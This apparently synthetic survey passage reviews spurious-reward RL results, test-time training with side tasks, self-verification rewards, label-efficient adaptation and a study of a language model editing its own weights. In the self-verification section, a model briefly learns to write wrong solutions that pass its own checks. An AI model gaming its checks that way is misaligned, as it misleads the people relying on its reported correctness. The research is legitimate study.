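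Some of the gains from majority voting might have little to do with the votes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including some from which it should have learned nothing. The table gives the MATH-500 gains reported in the first version of the paper.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
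| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The requested format | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points. A good prompt could do nearly as well without any training. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, one unrelated prompt raised the model's score by 19.4% compared with the default. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including this one. The papers' reported scores differ from official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and underestimating a model's starting score makes any training look better.

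Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so within the limits the pushes cancel out on average. Beyond the limits, only pushes back towards the old probability remain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with limits 20% above and below the old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies and the net push is upwards. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, whose effects largely balance. In this account, random rewards also sharpen the model.

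The effect of sharpening then depends on whether it strengthens good habits. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing computer code without running it. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which have different habits.

Wu and colleagues think memorisation is the main reason instead. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems in the same way, so all three maths benchmarks in Zuo and colleagues' main results are suspect for this model. It completed none of the problems from AIME 2025 or another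 newer benchmark.

To test the model on problems that were not in its training data, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised solutions.

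Later work questions whether memorisation is the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems don't overlap with the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math, and that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. For this model, as for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper argues that even a meaningless reward can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt brings out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and considers the question open.

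Memorisation can't easily explain all the gains from majority voting. Llama-3.1-8B could rarely complete MATH-500 problems from memory, and Wu and colleagues found that random rewards had little effect on its instruction-tuned version or made it worse. Yet majority voting raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 48.6% to 63.7% in Zuo and colleagues' tests and from 49.1% to 62.9% in *Beyond Majority Voting*. The votes therefore seem to provide information for this model.

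Majority-vote training also improved scores on AIME 2025, where random rewards largely stopped helping. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 3.1% to 9.9%, Qwen3-1.7B from 11.5% to 19.2% and Qwen3-8B from 20.7% to 27.4%. These gains are smaller than many of those on older benchmarks, and since the test has 30 problems, seven points is only about two more right answers. Training with ordinary majority votes on the random arithmetic problems would be a stricter test, but Wu and colleagues tried only correct, random and deliberately wrong rewards on those problems.

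## Signals that do not come from the model's own answers

Votes, confidence and entropy all come from the model's own answers, so they can't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. A signal from outside the model can conflict with its answers, and the easiest such signals to get are already in the inputs.

### Side tasks with known answers

If you turn a photograph upside down and ask a network how far you turned it, you know the right answer without needing a label. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used this task to adapt an image classifier:

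1. Build a network whose early layers feed two branches. One names the object, and the other predicts whether the picture's rotation is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
2. Train both branches together on the labelled source pictures, adding their losses.
3. When a new picture arrives, make randomly cropped and flipped copies of it, rotate them, and take ten gradient steps that improve the rotation predictions. These steps change the layers that both branches share.
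4. Classify the picture with the changed layers, then restore the original weights.

An online version takes one step per picture and keeps the changes. Both versions need the extra branch from the start, so they can't adapt an ordinary classifier that someone else has released.

On the strongest CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the online version averaged 20.4% error, compared with 22.6% for a related method that had the labelled source pictures and all the test pictures in advance. Tent reached 14.3%, but it used batch normalization, and the new normalization statistics account for most of its gain. On CIFAR-10.1, where Tent gave no improvement, training with the rotation branch reduced the error from 17.4% to 16.7%. The ten steps per picture reduced it further to 15.9%, a gain of only about 16 pictures out of 2,000.

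The side task has to suit the new pictures. On video frames, the ten steps raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, but left it at 70.2% for airplanes. Most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation and made the task too easy. Without those margins, the task was impossible when the airplane was in an empty sky, because it had no obvious right way up.

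Sun and colleagues express this condition with gradients. Let ℓ be the classification loss and s the rotation loss. A small step of size η on the rotation loss changes the classification loss to approximately

ℓ(new weights) ≈ ℓ(old weights) − η ∇ℓ · ∇s

The step helps if the product ∇ℓ · ∇s is positive. Suppose a network has two weights and ∇ℓ = (3, 1). If ∇s = (1, 2), the product is 5, and a step of 0.01 lowers the classification loss by about 0.05. If ∇s = (1, −4), the product is −1 and the loss rises. Across 75 combinations of corruption and strength, the correlation between the average product and the improvement in accuracy was 0.93. The requirement that the product be positive is the same kind of condition that Zhou and colleagues set for entropy, and checking it also requires labels.

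Filling in missing parts of a picture is a more widely useful task. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues used a network that divides a picture into patches, hides 75% of them and reconstructs the hidden pixels. For each new picture, they took 20 gradient steps to reduce the reconstruction error, hiding different patches each time, then classified the full picture and reset the weights. On the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions, this raised average accuracy from 32.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy in fog from 38.6% to 44.7%.

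Another test used five classes that have no natural upright position, such as jellyfish, under four types of corruption. Across 1,000 pictures, training on rotation reduced the number of correct answers by 18, while training on reconstruction increased it by 83. The two methods used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

The classifier also has to keep using the features that the side task improves. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore trained only the classification branch on labels, without changing the shared layers learned through reconstruction. When they also trained the shared layers on labels, the later reconstruction steps worked poorly. They attribute this to the loss of features that only the classifier needed.

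Training for longer was safer than with entropy, but only with plain gradient descent, where accuracy was still rising after 20 steps. With AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, accuracy rose and then fell, and knowing when to stop would have required labels.

The hidden pixels are real information about the new picture, and the model can predict them incorrectly. But they don't reveal the label, because every rotation and hidden patch would be the same in both worlds of the roads example. Side tasks help because the original labelled training linked their features to the right classes, and they fail if the shift breaks that link.

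### Learning from the text of the questions

For language models, the obvious side task is the one they originally learned. In any text, the next token is a correct answer that the model didn't produce. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) gives the simplest update rule:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here W is the weights and ℓₜ is the log loss on token t of the text the model is reading. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) adapt this idea to models not designed for such updates. They train a set of quickly changing weights to match a target computed from the model's internal state at the next position in the text.

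*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether training a model on the text of questions improves its answers. The method, TLM, skips questions with a perplexity below about 20 because the model already predicts them well. It counts the others more heavily the higher their perplexity, and updates only a small set of weights added to the model. In the main tests, the model trained on all the questions before answering any.

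The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first four scores measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two give the share of exactly correct answers.

| Questions | Unadapted | Tent | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.321 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.132 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.237 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.324 |
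| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.1% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 45.5% | 43.8% | 48.7% |

Entropy minimization ruined the answers to the specialist questions, while predicting the question text improved them. The size of that improvement is hard to interpret because an answer can score higher by sounding more like the reference without being more accurate. The exact scores are better evidence, but they improved by varying amounts. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 77.6% to 91.0%, while Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 83.8% to 84.2%. When the model updated every 100 questions as they arrived, the gains shrank in geography (from 0.076 to 0.034), medicine and finance but grew in agriculture.

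Hu and colleagues rely on the same gradient condition as the rotation method, but use the loss on the question instead of the rotation loss. They checked this condition using the correct answers and found that it held in 98.75% of 400 batches of specialist questions. But a question rarely contains its answer, so reading a thousand medical questions teaches a model the vocabulary and the usual topics, but not which treatment works.

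### Answers that are easier to check than to find

For some problems, a program can check an answer much more easily than anyone can find one. Suppose a model proposes sin(x²) as the integral of 2x cos(x²). That formula puts the integral from 0 to 1 at sin(1) − sin(0) ≈ 0.841. A program can estimate the same integral numerically and compare the two values. One match doesn't prove the formula, but a wrong formula is unlikely to match over several intervals.

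He and colleagues describe several methods that turn such checks into rewards. The checks include numerical integration, running a program against test cases, and passing a proof to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These checks can separate the two worlds because a wrong answer fails however confident the model is. Unlike a majority vote, they don't get worse as the model changes. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong on other inputs, and many questions have no such check.

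A model can also do the checking itself. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. To make 53 from 4, 7 and 25, you have to search for 7 × 4 + 25, but checking that answer takes only two operations.

The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for validation. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted again to judge whether it was correct. This verdict was the reward. For comparison, the same models were also trained with an entropy reward and with true rewards from an exact scoring program.

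Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that passed its own checks. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of solutions that were actually correct kept rising. The collapse seen with majority votes and entropy rewards did not occur.

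Self-verification depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just above 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the verdicts still come from the model. They are useful because checking a sum is easier than searching for the solution, and the model does it more reliably. This advantage disappears when checking requires the same knowledge as answering. A model that wrongly answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would probably also mark that answer correct. The evidence also covers only one kind of arithmetic puzzle, and the runs don't rule out a later collapse.

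### What a few labels add

Labels are most useful for deciding whether to trust an update. Suppose an original and an adapted classifier choose between two classes and disagree on 200 of 1,000 pictures. Exactly one classifier is right on each of those 200. If the adapted classifier is right on 70% of them, labelling 15 at random and counting which classifier is right more often will identify the better one about 95% of the time.

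Methods described as needing no labels often use some to choose their settings. In *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) measured how much this matters for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road or pedestrian. They used six methods to adapt networks from labelled, computer-generated street scenes (the source) to unlabelled real ones (the target).

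The table gives the best and worst results of four of the methods over a reasonable range of settings. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Best settings | Worst settings |
|---|---|---|
| AdvEnt | 43.7 | 6.9 |
| AdaptSegNet | 42.2 | 10.1 |
| IAST | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| CBST | 46.9 | 45.3 |

Some methods needed only a few labelled pictures to find good settings, and others needed many more. Wang, Suganuma and Okatani then fine-tuned the source network on the labelled pictures instead. With several dozen of these pictures, fine-tuning beat many of the label-free methods, even though it used none of the unlabelled target pictures.

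Label-free adaptation compares much better in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020), which tested a ResNet-18 image classifier. Its label-free method beat fine-tuning the whole network when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled target pictures, and beat fine-tuning only the last layer when there were fewer than 4,000. This may not conflict with the street-scene result, because a labelled street scene has a label for every pixel, while a picture for a classifier has just one. The labels of neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but several dozen labelled street scenes probably still carry more information than several dozen class labels. So no single number of labels is equivalent to a given label-free method across tasks.

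Labels and unlabelled data also work well together. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) added unlabelled pictures to a few labelled ones per class. This raised average accuracy by 10.9 points with the fewest labels, but by only 0.3 points with the most. With the unlabelled pictures, one label per class did about as well as four did without them.

Getting a few labels is often practical. *Enhancing Test Time Adaptation with Few-shot Guidance* (2024) points out that experts or users can label some examples before a model goes into use. Labels can also arrive during use, to correct errors before they build up. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does this with at most one label per batch.

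In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) combine entropy minimization with at most one label for every two batches, normally of 64 pictures each. They request a label when an unusually large share of a batch has low entropy, which they take as a sign that adaptation is going well. They label the picture on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model. On ImageNet-K, a shifted test set, the average error was 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for a 2025 method with one label per batch, and 58.1% and 58.2% for two methods with three labels per batch. The comparison has no label-free method, so it doesn't measure what the labels add. But it suggests that a model's confidence can help decide when to request a label, even if it is too unreliable to replace one.

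### A language model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to improve itself without gradients or an optimizer. A session went as follows:

1. The model answers 256 practice maths problems. A program grades the answers against the correct ones and reports how many were right and how many ran out of tokens.
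2. The model writes code that reads its weights and changes some of them.
3. It requests tests in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same practice problems, and receives the graded results. It can use up to 20 runs for these tests and for reading its internal activations.
4. If it wants to keep an edit, the program tests that edit on 256 reserved problems. The model then submits or withdraws it.

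The table shows all eight sessions that Fan and colleagues ran with this procedure. The changes are in percentage points, and the last column covers 490 unseen problems with eight answers each.

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Change on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger timing parameter in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction altered in the last layer | +6.6 | +4.0 |
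| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | | |
| 5 and 6 | Decay rates changed, then withdrawn | +0.2 each | |
| 8 | Slightly larger timing parameter in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The last edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edits in sessions 1 and 8 did equally well on the reserved problems but differed by six points on the unseen ones. The reserved test was small and allowed shorter answers, so it could filter out useless edits but couldn't rank the good ones. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

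The model chose the edits, but it did not supervise itself without labels, because correct answers determined the first report, every test result and the final check. The practice problems and the unseen problems also came from the same collection, so the experiment didn't test a distribution shift.

The gain seems to come mostly from finishing more answers. In an earlier session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were right. On one problem, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times. Counting unfinished answers doesn't require labels, so a label-free experiment might find some of the same edits. But a model can also finish sooner by giving up and guessing, and grading the answers guards against that.

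Smaller models from the same family did badly even with grades. The 2B model made no edit. The 4B model's edits left it unable to solve any test problem, and it withdrew them. The 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy. The model found that the largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the median, while the ratio was at most 163 in the other matrices it compared. It needed no labels to find this outlier, but it used graded tests to choose a repair. That repair capped extreme weights in 20 matrices and brought accuracy back to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, close to the original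 58.5%. Fog and unfamiliar questions don't change the weights, so a search for damaged weights would find nothing to repair.
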